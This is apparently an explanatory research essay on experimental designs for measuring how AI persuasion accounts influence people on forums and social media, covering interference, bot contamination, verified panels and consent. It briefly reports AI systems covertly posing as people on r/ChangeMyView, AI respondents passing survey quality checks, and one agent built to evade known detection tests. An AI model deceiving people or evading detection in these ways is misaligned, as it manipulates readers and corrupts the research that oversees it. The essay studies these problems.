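In a *bipartite* experiment, the researchers assign treatment to one kind of unit and measure outcomes on another. For a persuasion study, the treated units could be AI accounts and the outcome units could be people. The team might create 40 accounts, give each its own set of threads to cover, and toss a coin to decide whether each account posts or stays silent. A person's exposure is then

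$$e_i = \sum_k w_{ik} z_k$$

where $z_k$ is 1 if account $k$ is active and 0 if it is silent, and $w_{ik}$ is the share of person $i$'s contact with the agents that would come from account $k$ if all of them were active. If Ana reads threads covered equally by four accounts and three are active, her exposure is 0.75. The team estimates how support changes as exposure rises from 0 to 1.

This design suits a team without access to the platform's systems, because the team only needs to control its own accounts. It also matches the decision a developer or moderator faces about whether to let certain accounts operate.

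The main weakness is that people who read widely all end up with similar exposure. If each person reads threads covered by $k$ accounts in equal measure, the variance of exposure is $1/(4k)$, compared with 1/4 when everyone gets either full exposure or none. The study then needs about $k$ times as many people for the same precision. As with whole communities, the number of coin tosses also limits precision, so a study with 40 accounts may provide little more information than 40 independent observations. The estimate also assumes that support rises in a straight line with exposure, which is not true of the earlier curve, where each further automated account persuades less than the last.

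LinkedIn studies its feed with a bipartite design, which changes what viewers see and measures the effect on the people who create posts. Since one viewer may follow many creators, a creator's audience can contain both treated and control viewers. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* defines a creator's "loss rate" as the share of that audience, weighted by past interactions, that is not in the creator's assigned group. If every creator has a loss rate of $L$, the treated share of the audience is $1-L$ for treated creators and $L$ for control creators. In a linear model, comparing the two groups of creators then captures $1-2L$ of the full effect.

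LinkedIn's previous method left a loss rate of about 30%, at which an experiment would capture only 40% of the effect. Dropping the creators with the worst loss rates removed 85% of the sample but barely lowered the overall rate, because their viewers still followed the remaining creators. The new method drops a few creators at a time and reassigns their viewers, which brought the loss rate below 10%. At that rate, an experiment would capture more than 80% of the effect.

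That method first excludes the creators with the largest audiences, typically the top 0.1%. An AI persuasion study that did the same would leave out the accounts that could spread an argument furthest.

### Splitting the platform into separate markets

A platform could also randomly split its users and posts into two halves and show each user only the posts in their own half. The agents would operate in one half. Treated and control posts would no longer compete for the same readers, and if each half had its own recommender, neither recommender would train on data from the other half. Brennan and colleagues call this a "user-corpus co-diverted" experiment.

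The drawback of splitting the platform is that each half is smaller and has fewer posts to recommend. This may matter little for a video service with millions of items, but on a forum it breaks up conversations. In the earlier posting example, where the global effect was two extra posts a day, a random split leaves each user with 10 contacts instead of 20. If people respond to each remaining contact as before, the effect in the treated half is $1/(1-0.25)$, or 1.33 extra posts a day. This is closer to the true effect than the individual-level test's estimate of 1, but still a third too low.

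Splitting the platform along existing communities would preserve more conversations, but the two halves might already differ before the study. The platform would also have to confine each background bot to one half to keep bots from reconnecting the halves.

### Turning the agents on and off

A *switchback* experiment treats the whole platform at some times and nobody at others. On any given day, all posts are in the same condition, so treated posts can't take views from control posts. In the opening example, the forum's team would find an average of 100 views both on days with AI replies and on days without them.

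The weakness is *carryover*, where the treatment in one period still affects outcomes in the next. Holtz and colleagues give the example of Airbnb guests who visit the site several times over days or weeks before booking. Carryover is a worse problem for persuasion, because persuasion is meant to have a lasting effect.

Suppose each week of AI replies adds 1 point to average support for the congestion charge, and 80% of any accumulated change lasts from one week to the next. After four weeks, about 41% of a change remains, which is close to the result in the British survey for conversations with GPT-4o. If the agents ran permanently, support would eventually rise by $1/(1-0.8)$, or 5 points. If they run only every second week, support eventually alternates between 2.78 points above its starting level at the end of each active week and 2.22 points above at the end of each inactive week. The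 switchback estimate is the difference, 0.56 points, which is 11% of the true 5-point effect.

In general, if a share $r$ of the change survives each period, strict alternation captures

$$\frac{\text{difference in means}}{\text{global effect}} = \frac{1-r}{1+r}$$

Choosing the active weeks by coin toss gives active and inactive weeks similar histories on average. This raises the captured share to $1-r$, or 20% here, which is still far too little.

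Exposure carries over much less, because how many agent posts people see today depends mostly on whether the agents are posting today. So $r$ is close to zero, and the switchback captures nearly all of the effect. The one exception is old AI replies, which can keep attracting readers, so the team must either hide them or count only views of new threads.

Engagement lies somewhere in between. Daily switching could work well if readers react only to what is in front of them. But in the sleep-reminder experiment, a campaign raised total use by about 2.1%, and use was still 0.8% to 1.0% higher for six weeks afterward. A team that chose the active days at random can check for carryover by comparing inactive days that follow an active day with inactive days that follow another inactive day. If engagement differs, the treatment is carrying over.

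The usual remedy is a *washout*, a period without treatment long enough for the earlier effect to disappear before the next measurement. If 80% of a change in support survives each week, 95% of it fades in 14 weeks. The effect also needs 14 weeks of treatment to reach 95% of its full size, so one complete cycle takes 28 weeks, and fewer than two cycles fit in a year. With so few periods, the effect of a rise in fuel prices during one of them could easily be mistaken for an effect of the agents.

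Even a 14-week washout may be too short. In the comparison of AI with human experts, about 15% of the attitude change remained after five to ten months, which suggests that persuasion fades quickly at first and then slowly. The washout must also last until data from the active period no longer affects the recommendations. In the sleep-reminder experiment, late-night use had still not returned to normal after eight weeks.

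For attitudes, it makes more sense to switch the agents on only once in each community, at a random date, and leave them on. The team compares communities where the agents are active with those still waiting, so the comparison doesn't depend on opinions returning to their starting point.

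## How can a study detect contamination and make sure its outcomes come from people?

Even with a careful design, a team doesn't know how much interference remains. It can test for influence between users with the experiment's own data, but finding contamination by background bots requires other evidence, mainly records of what each user saw and outcomes from people whose identity the team has checked.

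### Running two versions side by side

Without interference between users, assigning individuals and assigning whole communities estimate the same effect. If a study runs both designs at the same time and their results differ by more than chance can explain, users must be affecting one another. *Testing for arbitrary interference on experimentation platforms* (Pouget-Abadie, Saint-Jacques and colleagues, 2017) turns this comparison into a formal test that needs no model of how influence spreads. On the traffic platform with 400 communities, the team would pick 200 at random and assign their users individually, and assign the other 200 as whole units.

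Saveski, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Network Effects*, ran the test on two changes to LinkedIn's feed ranking. They also compared the two versions on activity from before each change, when a gap would have meant bad luck or faulty assignment, and found no significant gap. The first experiment covered 20% of LinkedIn's users for two weeks and found no significant interference. The second covered 36% for four weeks, and its estimated effect on engagement was 2.6 times as large when the team assigned clusters rather than individual users. The p-value for that difference was 0.256 before the team subtracted each user's earlier activity to reduce noise, and 0.048 after.

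Even the 0.048 is doubtful, because dividing the published difference by its published standard deviation gives 0.57, which corresponds to a p-value that is also about 0.57. The same calculation reproduces the first experiment's p-values, so the second set of results probably contains a misprint. The Facebook Jobs experiment is a better example of the test working. Karrer and colleagues run both versions by default. Given the margins of error they reported, a gap as large as the one between that experiment's two estimates would arise by chance about one time in 50.

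If the two versions agree, there may still be interference that the test is too weak to detect. Suppose AI replies raise their recipients' support by 3 points, and replies to others in the community raise it by another 0.5. Assuming the same variation between communities as before, the test would miss this spillover about two times in three, even if all 200,000 users on the traffic platform answered the survey.

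The test also can't detect influence that reaches both versions equally. Only 28.5% of ties on LinkedIn fell inside the clusters in the first experiment and 21% in the second, so most spillover would have crossed between clusters. A background bot that reposts the agents' arguments everywhere would bias both versions by the same amount, and the test would show no difference between them. The test can also miss positive and negative spillovers that cancel out inside a community.

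Companies often release a change in steps to a growing share of users, and *Detecting Interference in A/B Testing with Increasing Allocation* (2022) describes a test that uses these steps. In the linear posting model, the difference in means stays constant across the steps despite the spillover, so the team would have to compare the control group's average across the steps. A rise in fuel prices between two steps could then look like spillover.

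### Reshuffling other people's assignments

A randomization test measures how unusual the result would be if the treatment did nothing. In that case everyone's outcome would have been the same under any assignment, so a computer can redraw the assignment thousands of times and count how often chance produces a result as large as the real one. This method doesn't work directly for spillover, because the AI replies may well affect their recipients, and nobody knows what a treated user would have said without an AI reply.

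In *Exact P-values for Network Interference*, Athey, Eckles and Imbens (2015) test for contamination by choosing a set of *focal* users. The test uses only these users' outcomes and keeps their assignments fixed while a computer redraws everyone else's. If other people's treatment has no effect, the focal users' outcomes would be the same in every redraw.

Suppose a study has four focal users, each with one contact outside the focal group, and the agents replied to two of these contacts. The focal users whose contacts got replies have support scores of 62 and 60, and the other two have scores of 51 and 49, so the group averages differ by 11 points. There are six ways to choose two contacts out of four, and they give gaps of 11, 2, 0, 0, −2 and −11. Two of the six are at least as large as the observed gap, ignoring sign, so the p-value is 1/3. With 20 focal users and ten treated contacts,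 there would be 184,756 possible assignments, and the test could detect much subtler patterns.

The p-value is valid for any network and any sample size. However, the test uses only the focal users' outcomes and leaves out the other users' outcomes, which loses data. Focal users should also be far apart in the network for the test to have good power (*Experimenting with Networks*, 2025).

The method can also test whether influence spreads through ties that the team dropped from its contact graph. That would help a team that has removed suspected bots from the graph, if each bot links only some users. It wouldn't help with a bot whose posts everyone sees, because redrawing the assignments doesn't change which focal users are more exposed to that bot.

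### Testing the exposure mapping

A team can check its exposure mapping against the data. If a person's outcome depends only on their own treatment and the share of their direct contacts who got AI replies, then among people who match on both, outcomes should not depend on whether their contacts' contacts got AI replies. Tiwari and Basu (2026), in *Randomization tests for model specification in causal inference under network interference*, subtract the part of each outcome that the mapping explains and test whether the remainder is still related to treatment elsewhere in the network.

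*A Design-Based Approach to Testing and Inference in (Quasi-)Experiments with Spillovers* (Park, 2026) applied the same logic to two anti-poverty programmes. For a public-works programme in India, the data were consistent with the original assumption that spillovers reached about 20 km. For cash transfers in Kenya, the tests rejected the original 2 km radius for every outcome, and the smallest radius they did not reject was often 4 to 6 km or more. Correcting this lowered the estimated multiplier, the increase in local economic activity per dollar transferred, from 2.5 to 1.6. A team that assumes influence stops at direct contacts could be wrong by a similar amount.

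However, no test can catch every wrong mapping. *On the Impossibility of Specification Testing of Interference Models* (Gao, Harshaw and colleagues, 2026) proves that a test's worst-case rate of rejecting a correct mapping and its worst-case rate of missing a wrong one add up to at least 100%. By this standard, ignoring the data and rejecting 5% of mappings at random does as well as any test can, because it misses 95% of the wrong ones.

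The proof relies on cases like a forum where half the users support the congestion charge and half oppose it, in no particular pattern. Suppose AI replies have no effect in one version of the forum, while in another every reply makes its recipient switch sides. In both versions, about half of the treated users and half of the control users end up supporting the charge, so no analysis can tell the two apart, however many users there are. Gao and colleagues extend this result to spillover and to any exposure mapping.

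Real persuasion is unlikely to balance so perfectly, but a team still has to say in advance what kind of spillover it is looking for. Gao and colleagues give a test that reliably finds spillover in large studies if each person's outcome changes linearly with the share of their contacts who are treated. The test also requires that nobody has too many contacts for the size of the study, and a bot that talks to thousands of people would violate that requirement. When such a test finds nothing, the team can rule out spillover of that form above a certain size, which it should report.

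### Logging what each subject saw

Tests for interference don't identify its source. To find out whether background bots reacted to the agents, the team needs a log of every post each subject saw, with the time and the account that wrote it. The team can then compare how many posts from suspected bots each group saw.

In the earlier example, where bots followed the agents into treated users' threads, the log would show six background bots per treated user and four per control user. The counts from the month before the study matter as much as this gap. If users in both groups met five bots each that month, control users now meet one fewer, and their group no longer shows the platform without the agents. If control users had still met five during the study, the extra bots treated users met would have come from outside the experiment, and the comparison would remain a fair estimate of the added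 effect.

Errors in bot detection make such gaps look smaller. If a detector has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, a true gap of 10 percentage points in the share of posts written by bots appears as 7.5 points, by the same arithmetic used to correct for detector error.

Comparing only treated and control users who met equally many bots creates the same bias as filtering on behaviour during the study, because the agents helped determine how many bots each user met. Researchers can use the log to diagnose contamination, but they can't remove it by matching users this way.

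Outcome counts need similar detail. Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Causal inference with dyadic data in randomized experiments*, analyze WeChat outcomes for each pair of users, which splits a person's total messages by contact. On the forum, pairwise records would let the team count only votes and replies from accounts it had classed as human before the study. Li and colleagues' estimators assume that the outcome for a pair of users depends only on those two users' treatment. Bots that follow the agents would break this assumption, because how often a bot replies to Carla would then depend on whether Ben got an AI reply.

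If the log shows that nearly every control user read the agents' posts, the study has no clean control group. For such cases, Celli, Cerqua and Pellegrini (2026), in *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals*, suggest forecasting untreated outcomes from past data. The team would use data from earlier months to predict what support would have been without the agents, then subtract that prediction from the support it observed. This avoids contaminated controls but assumes that opinion would have stayed predictable, which becomes less likely as the study gets longer.

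### Placebo accounts

An AI reply does several things apart from making an argument. It makes a thread livelier, may attract bots and can make users suspicious. *Placebo accounts* separate these effects from the argument. They use the same model and post as often and at the same length as the evaluated agents, but their content is neutral. Suppose the team randomly assigns communities to three groups and gets these results:

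| Accounts the team added | Average support | Replies from background bots per thread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0 | 1.0 |
| Placebo accounts | 54.5 | 1.6 |
| Evaluated agents | 58.0 | 2.4 |

The added effect is still 58.0 − 55.0 = 3.0 points. The placebo group shows that the arguments raised support by 3.5 points, while the presence of more automated accounts lowered it by 0.5. It also shows that background bots posted 0.6 extra replies in response to activity of any kind and another 0.8 in response to the arguments.

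This interpretation depends on how well the two sets of accounts match. If moderators remove more of the persuasive replies than the neutral ones, the comparison mixes the effect of the arguments with the effect of moderation. The neutral content also must not change opinions on the issue being studied. For example, a placebo account that posts about traffic jams could make people more favourable to a congestion charge. Splitting the communities into three groups instead of two widens the margin of error for each comparison by about 22%.

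### Repeating the estimate with several detector thresholds

Any analysis that excludes suspected bots depends on the detector's threshold. The team can use scores from before the study to repeat the estimate at several thresholds and see whether it changes. In the example below, 20 of every 100 subjects are bots that don't respond to the agents, and the average effect on the 80 people is 4 points. But the people the detector mistakes for bots are heavy posters, whose support rises by 6 points.

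| Threshold | Bots removed | People removed | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0% | 0% | 3.2 |
| Strict evidence needed | 50% | 0% | 3.6 |
| Moderate | 80% | 5% | 3.7 |
| Weak evidence enough | 95% | 30% | 3.1 |

The estimate rises as the filter removes bots, then falls once it removes many people, and it never reaches 4. The team would see only the last column and the total share removed, so it couldn't pick the best threshold. The team would learn that the result is positive at every threshold but that its size depends on the filter. A stable estimate would be reassuring only if the detector can recognize the bots on the platform, because a detector that flagged accounts at random would also give stable results.

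### Verified-human panels

A study can instead measure outcomes on a *verified-human panel*, a group of users the team has confirmed are people, for example by meeting them or checking identity documents. The team recruits the panel before assigning treatment and compares treated with control members. Votes and replies from bots then can't enter the outcome directly, though bots can still influence the members.

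How a study recruits participants affects how many bots get in. *Public opinion trends in American society* (2026) argues that AI is a much greater threat when respondents can volunteer for a sample than when researchers pick them beforehand, and that face-to-face interviews nearly eliminate the threat. A team could therefore invite the owners of randomly selected accounts on the platform instead of advertising for participants.

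The main problem is selection, because people who agree to identify themselves to researchers may be more trusting, less political or more in need of the payment. Suppose a fifth of users join the panel, and the agents move them by 2 points but move everyone else by 4. The panel's result is correct for its members, but the average effect across the platform is 3.6 points. Weighting the panel to match the platform on age or posting history helps only if those characteristics explain the difference. Long-standing panels add another problem, because people who answer many surveys may differ from those who don't.

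Verification also confirms only who owns the account. A real person can still hand the questionnaire to an AI system.

### Are AI systems already answering surveys?

In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (PNAS, 2025), the political scientist Sean Westwood showed that an AI respondent could pass standard survey quality checks. It passed them 99.8% of the time, according to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Bots Can Manipulate Online Polls, New Research Shows*. A coherent answer is therefore no longer good evidence that a person wrote it, and a team surveying forum users online can't rely on the usual attention checks to keep bots out.

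That this can happen doesn't mean it happens often. *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) points out that completing one survey is much easier than joining a managed panel, building a credible history and going unnoticed for months. It also distinguishes autonomous agents from people who use a chatbot to help with their answers. One author works for the survey platform Prolific and another used to advise it, but the distinction is sound.

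The best evidence on how common AI agents are in online surveys is *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, in which Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) gave the same survey to people in person, to AI agents and to participants on seven online platforms. Among in-person participants, 2.4% failed at least one of five tests for AI agents, compared with 6% on Prolific, between 8.6% and 19.6% on five other platforms, and 41% on MTurk. If the tests catch every agent, correcting for false positives lowers the estimates to about 3.7% for Prolific and 39.5% for MTurk.

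That assumption held for all the fully autonomous agents whose designers did not know the tests. One agent whose designer knew them was never caught, but it cost $6.23 per survey to run, while participants earned $1. The tests were less reliable when a person helped the agent, and in one setup of this kind they missed a third of the responses.

A failed test doesn't prove that an AI agent answered, because people who look up or paste answers could fail too, as Zhang and colleagues note. In a pilot on Prolific, *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026) found that 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. Many of them may have consulted a chatbot, but if Zhang and colleagues' figure for Prolific is roughly right, very few could have been autonomous agents. An investigation described in the Association for Psychological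 Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* traced earlier waves of apparent survey bots to people abroad who knew little English and were answering for money.

Pasted answers are a problem for an influence study too, because they don't record the participant's own opinion.

Suspect answers can change results. Zhang and colleagues asked participants how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on MTurk and 0.86 among people they met in person. After they removed the flagged responses, MTurk's average fell to 1.22, which was not significantly different from the in-person average. This question probably exaggerates the problem, because people who use AI for surveys are likely to approve of it.

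### Bounds when the bot share is uncertain

If a team can't remove the bots, it can still calculate which effects on people fit its data. Rearranging the formula for a mixture of people and bots gives

$$\text{effect on people} = \frac{\text{estimate} - q \times \text{effect on bots}}{1-q}$$

where $q$ is the share of bots among the subjects whose answers count. Suppose the estimate is 3 points and $q$ lies between 10% and 30%. If bots don't respond to the agents, the effect on people is between 3/0.9 = 3.3 and 3/0.7 = 4.3 points. The range widens quickly if they might respond:

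| Assumed effect on bots | Effect on people if 10% are bots | Effect on people if 30% are bots | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3 | 4.3 | 3.3 to 4.3 |
| 0 to +3 points | 3.0 to 3.3 | 3.0 to 4.3 | 3.0 to 4.3 |
| 0 to +10 points | 2.2 to 3.3 | 0 to 4.3 | 0 to 4.3 |
| −10 to +10 points | 2.2 to 4.4 | 0 to 8.6 | 0 to 8.6 |

If the team assumes nothing about how the bots behave, bots could move by up to 100 points in either direction on this scale, and the effect on people could be anywhere from −39 to +47. How much the team can narrow this range depends on what it knows about the bots' behaviour.

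The team can calculate how strongly bots would have to respond to explain the whole result by dividing the estimate by $q$, the share of subjects that are bots. For a 3-point estimate, this is 10 points if 30% of subjects are bots and 30 points if 10% are. The team can then compare this figure with the change it observes among accounts that are almost certainly automated. If those accounts barely change, bots are unlikely to explain the effect, unless the better-disguised ones behave differently.

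These ranges leave out sampling error. If the estimate is 3 points with a margin of error of 1 point, the range in the first row of the table becomes 2.2 (2/0.9) to 5.7 (4/0.7) points.

They also assume the same share of bots in both groups. Suppose the agents have no effect on anyone, people average 55 and bots average 80. If bots give 10% of the answers in the control group but 14% in the treated group, because the agents' threads attracted more of them, the averages are 57.5 and 58.5. The team would report a one-point effect that doesn't exist. Fixing the list of subjects before the agents start posting prevents newly arrived bots from causing this error, but the team must still check that suspected bots gave the same share of answers in each group.

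## What can be learned without posting anything to the platform?

When the evaluated agents post in public, background bots can follow them around the forum and bystanders can read the posts. A team can avoid both problems by posting nothing to the platform and changing only what consenting readers see on their own screens.

### Changing one person's feed

The usual tool is a browser extension. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a guide to such experiments, describes how the extension intercepts the posts a site sends to a participant's browser and edits the feed before the participant sees it. The platform doesn't need to cooperate, and other users' feeds don't change.

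*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) used this method on X with 1,256 participants during the 2024 US presidential campaign. An earlier draft, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), gives the details. The researchers used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democratic norms, which made up about a tenth of the average feed. One experiment moved these posts far down participants' feeds for a week, and a second inserted extra ones. Each had a control group with unaltered feeds.

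Participants who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party than their control group, on a scale from 0 to 100 (95% interval: 0.2 to 4.1). Those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder than theirs (0.2 to 4.8). The first experiment cut exposure by 91%, while the second raised it by only 23%. If feelings changed in proportion to exposure, the second effect would have been about half a degree. Its interval includes half a degree, so the similar size of the two effects, which Piccardi and colleagues call symmetric, may be a coincidence.

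*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five other ways of ranking or adding posts on Facebook, Reddit and X, with 9,386 participants over six months. Together, they lowered an index of hostility between party supporters by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees.

Both experiments estimate only the direct effect of changing participants' own feeds, because a few thousand participants are a tiny share of a large platform's users. Stray and colleagues say their design can't estimate what would happen if a platform changed everyone's feed. They expect the effect would be larger, since users who became less hostile would share less hostile posts and the people who write posts would adapt. Six months may have been long enough to measure the lasting effect on participants,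 as they think it was, but other users had no reason to change their behavior.

A team could evaluate AI agents the same way, by having the extension insert the agents' replies into the pages that treated readers see. On the congestion-charge forum, background bots would still post as usual but couldn't upvote, answer or follow the agents. The team would therefore measure the direct effect at today's level of background bots, without the bots' reactions, which belong in the added effect.

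The extension could also hide posts from suspected background bots, but the experiment would miss the influence that people pass on to each other. Suppose the bots' posts raise their readers' support for the charge by 2 points, and each person's support also rises by half a point for every point that their contacts' average support rises. The bots then raise support by 4 points in total. A reader whose extension hides the bots still hears from contacts whom the bots have persuaded, so the experiment would find an effect of 2 points at most.

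The participants in these designs are also an unusual group. The extensions don't work in phone apps, where most people use social media. Only 1,256 of the 5,626 people who began Piccardi and colleagues' screening finished the study. Participants in the six-month experiment could still see unaltered feeds on their phones, which probably made the measured effects smaller.

### Controlling the comments under a post

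In *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, researchers controlled which comments people could see under a Facebook post without using a browser extension. They paid to place posts on Facebook but wrote none of the comments that readers saw. They first advertised posts for a racial justice organization to about 135,000 users and collected their comments. They then showed one of these posts to about a million other users through 72 ads. Depending on the ad, people could open a comment section that had no comments, two supportive comments, two opposing comments or one of each.

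Anyone could still comment. To keep new comments from changing what later readers saw, a program immediately hid each one from everyone except its author and the team.

The table gives the share of people who took each action when there were no comments, and the change in percentage points when there were.

| Action | No comments | Two supportive | One of each | Two opposing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
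| Expanded the post | 0.254% | +0.049 | +0.049 | +0.048 |
| Clicked the link | 0.228% | +0.003 (not significant) | +0.012 (not significant) | +0.034 |
| Reacted, commented or shared | 0.020% | −0.003 (not significant) | +0.002 (not significant) | +0.009 |

The last figure is a 43% increase, but it amounts to only about 24 extra actions among 265,000 people.

Facebook's data couldn't show whether the comments changed anyone's opinion, so the team also ran a survey experiment with 3,868 participants. Opposing comments lowered support for the organization and its cause by 0.12 standard deviations. They also reduced the share of people willing to donate possible lottery winnings by 5.3 percentage points, from a baseline of 73%. Supportive comments had no clear effect on either. Counting only clicks would have made the opposing comments look helpful to the organization.

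Hiding new comments gives every reader the treatment the team intended and largely stops readers from influencing one another, but it also prevents the team from observing the discussion that would have followed. The team therefore estimates the effect of a fixed comment section on its readers. A live section might have had a weaker effect, because most of the extra reactions, comments and shares that opposing comments prompted supported the post. It might also have had a stronger effect if early critics had attracted others.

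The same method could measure how a few AI comments affect bystanders, which experiments with private chatbots can't do. But it couldn't measure the global effect, which includes what happens when people reply to the comments or repeat them elsewhere.

### Comparing people who did and did not see a campaign

Observational studies compare, without intervening, people who happened to see an influence campaign with people who didn't. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) did this for the 2016 US election in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*. They surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users several times, collected the posts of every account these users followed, and counted those from the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake American accounts. In an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Impact of Internet Research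 Agency Tweets*, co-author Joshua Tucker stresses that people, not software, ran these accounts, so the study isn't evidence about automated ones.

In the last month of the campaign, respondents' timelines averaged about 4 posts a day from the Russian accounts, compared with 35 from politicians and 106 from national news media. One per cent of respondents accounted for 70% of exposure to the Russian posts, and 10% accounted for 98%. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many of these posts in their timelines as Democrats or independents.

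Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the campaign and changes in people's positions on issues, perceptions of polarization or votes. They estimate that it changed the vote for Donald Trump among Twitter users by −0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval of −1.15 to 0.78.

Trump won Wisconsin by 0.77 points. If about a fifth of the state's voters used Twitter, the same share as among American adults, and the campaign affected nobody else, an effect at the top of that range would have changed the margin by 0.78 × 2 × 0.21, or about 0.33 points, which is less than half of Trump's lead. The effect is doubled because each voter who switches from Clinton to Trump changes the margin by two votes.

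This calculation treats the relationship as causal, which Eady and colleagues warn against because exposure was not random. Comparing each person's answers over time removes stable differences between people, but not differences in how their opinions would have changed without exposure. Even if exposure had been random, the study would have estimated its effect on the people exposed, not the campaign's effect on the whole electorate. Many of those people already supported Trump and could hardly move further towards him. The most exposed 1% were only about 15 people, too few to learn much about heavy exposure.

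Twitter never told researchers who saw which posts, so the study counts posts that could have appeared in someone's feed. If half of the respondents classed as exposed never saw a Russian post, the difference between the exposed and unexposed groups would be half the true effect.

The comparison group may have encountered the campaign too. *Suspended accounts align with the Internet Research Agency misinformation campaign* (2023) reports that other accounts Twitter suspended had a similar message, so respondents with no recorded exposure may have read similar posts. Hendrix also cites the Mueller report's finding that American news outlets quoted tweets from the Russian accounts as the views of ordinary Americans. Jamieson (2019) studies this route in *How Russian Hackers and Trolls Exploited U.S. Media in 2016*. Influence through news coverage would have reached both groups, so the difference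 between their results would not include it.

Jack Holmes, an Esquire writer quoted in CJR, raised a different objection, asking why anyone would study Twitter when the campaign had focused on Facebook. Eady and colleagues agree that their results apply only to Twitter. They estimate that 32 million American users could have seen the Russian posts there in eight months, while Facebook put its own figure at 126 million over two years.

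*Analyzing Twitter Users' Behavior Before and After Contact* (2020) found significant changes in users' behavior after Russian accounts contacted them, but this is weaker evidence because a dramatic news story could have both attracted the Russian accounts to certain users and changed what those users tweeted afterwards.

### Learning from days when a campaign goes quiet

In *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds*, Almond, Du and Vogel (2022) studied Russian public holidays, which interrupt trolling for reasons unrelated to American politics. Posts from the Internet Research Agency's accounts fell by 35% on these holidays, and betting markets gave Democrats a better chance of winning the 2016 election on the same days. A holiday affects the whole platform at once, so this method, unlike Eady and colleagues' comparison, can detect influence that passes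 between users.

However, the market data covered only about 14 of these holidays before the election, and some were not specific to Russia. One of these, International Women's Day, could have brought Hillary Clinton favourable coverage in the United States. Almond and colleagues also cite a security company's report that a hacking group linked to the Russian government seemed to stop work on Russian holidays, so a pause in hacking could partly explain any effect on the odds.

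Opinions probably don't change fast enough to explain the result either. In the earlier switchback example, permanent AI replies raised support by 5 points, and 80% of any change remained after each week. At those rates, cutting the replies by 35% for one day would lower support by about 0.05 points. A visible one-day change in the odds more likely reflects what traders were reading than a change in how people intended to vote.

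Account takedowns are a longer interruption, but researchers need to know when each account disappeared. Almond and colleagues note that Twitter did not disclose these dates, so they could only try to infer them. The timing must also be unrelated to other causes of opinion change, which is doubtful if a platform removes accounts when a campaign is most active or just before an election.

Researchers can compare communities that a takedown affected to different degrees. Suppose a platform removes a network of accounts that supports the congestion charge. Average support falls from 58 to 57 in communities where the accounts posted often, and rises from 55 to 55.5 where they rarely posted. The takedown appears to have lowered support by 1.5 points. That estimate is correct only if support would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both sets of communities. This is easier to believe if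 support followed similar trends in both over the previous months. Researchers must also measure support by surveying the same people before and after the takedown, not by counting likes and replies.

A survey after the takedown would measure the effect of removing the accounts. If 80% of their past influence survives each week, a survey one week later would detect only a fifth of that influence. The researchers would also have to check whether the old posts remained online and whether the operators had opened new accounts.

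Documenting how a campaign produces its content is much easier than measuring its effect on readers' opinions. DiResta opens an October 2026 article with Iranian state propagandists who used Anthropic's AI model Claude to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns, and links to an Anthropic threat report. An AI company can see what people ask its model to write, and a platform can count the posts. Neither record includes readers' opinions or what those opinions would have been without the campaign.

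### Simulated platforms

On a simulated platform, researchers can observe what would have happened without the treatment. *Can We Validate Counterfactual Estimations in the Presence of General Network Interference?* (2025) describes a social network of 1,000 agents running on GPT-3.5. The researchers simulated an experiment on this network, and also simulated the network with every agent treated and with none treated. The difference between the last two simulations is the true global effect. They then checked how close three estimators, including the ordinary difference in means, came to this effect. Their own method performed well in this network and five other test cases without using data on who influenced whom.

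The forum team could use such a simulation before spending money on a real study. The team could add a bot that reposts everything, run several designs and discard those that miss the known effect. But passing only shows that a design works for the kinds of interference built into the simulation.

The simulated effect itself is weak evidence about people. Compared with people, language models may be swayed by different arguments, keep responding to repeated messages for longer and give more uniform answers. Simulations like this are also a poor way to study how people react to bots, because every account runs on a language model and the "people" differ from the "bots" only in their instructions.

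### Consent and bystanders

People can consent to an experiment without knowing exactly what it will change. Piccardi and colleagues gave participants only essential information about the study's purpose, and 74% later said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X. Researchers can describe the possible changes beforehand and explain afterwards which one they made.

Consent is much harder to get when AI accounts post in public, because anyone may read or answer them. Jaidka and Ahmed describe how the covert accounts on r/ChangeMyView profiled users without their consent. US federal research rules let an ethics board waive consent if, among other conditions, the risk is minimal and the study would otherwise be impracticable. Columbia University's ethics board approved the experiment in *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, although the million Facebook users in it didn't know they were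 taking part. But the team chose comments by real users partly so that people wouldn't be exposed to artificial arguments without their knowledge, as they would be in a study of covert AI accounts.

A team that wants to post publicly could ask moderators for permission and tell everyone, in both treated and control communities, that some accounts may be AI. The comparison would remain fair, but it would measure how much agents influence people who suspect they are present. In Orchinik and Rand's experiments, a warning about AI's possible motives roughly halved attitude change. A notice also isn't consent from each reader, so this design suits mild arguments about traffic better than attempts to change votes.

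Hiding content is usually easier to justify than adding it. When Piccardi and colleagues inserted hostile posts, participants' anger while using the feed rose by 5 points on a 100-point scale. Eady and colleagues say that ethical and legal constraints rule out randomly showing people posts from a foreign influence campaign during an election.

### What data can researchers get?

Eady and colleagues could reconstruct people's timelines because Twitter's data was openly available in 2016, but X ended free access to its data interface in 2023. Browser extensions can partly replace that access, and they measure exposure better because they record what appears on a participant's screen. In this way, Stray and colleagues collected 196 million items that participants had seen in their feeds. The method works only for people who install the extension, and the records include posts by other users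 who never agreed to take part.

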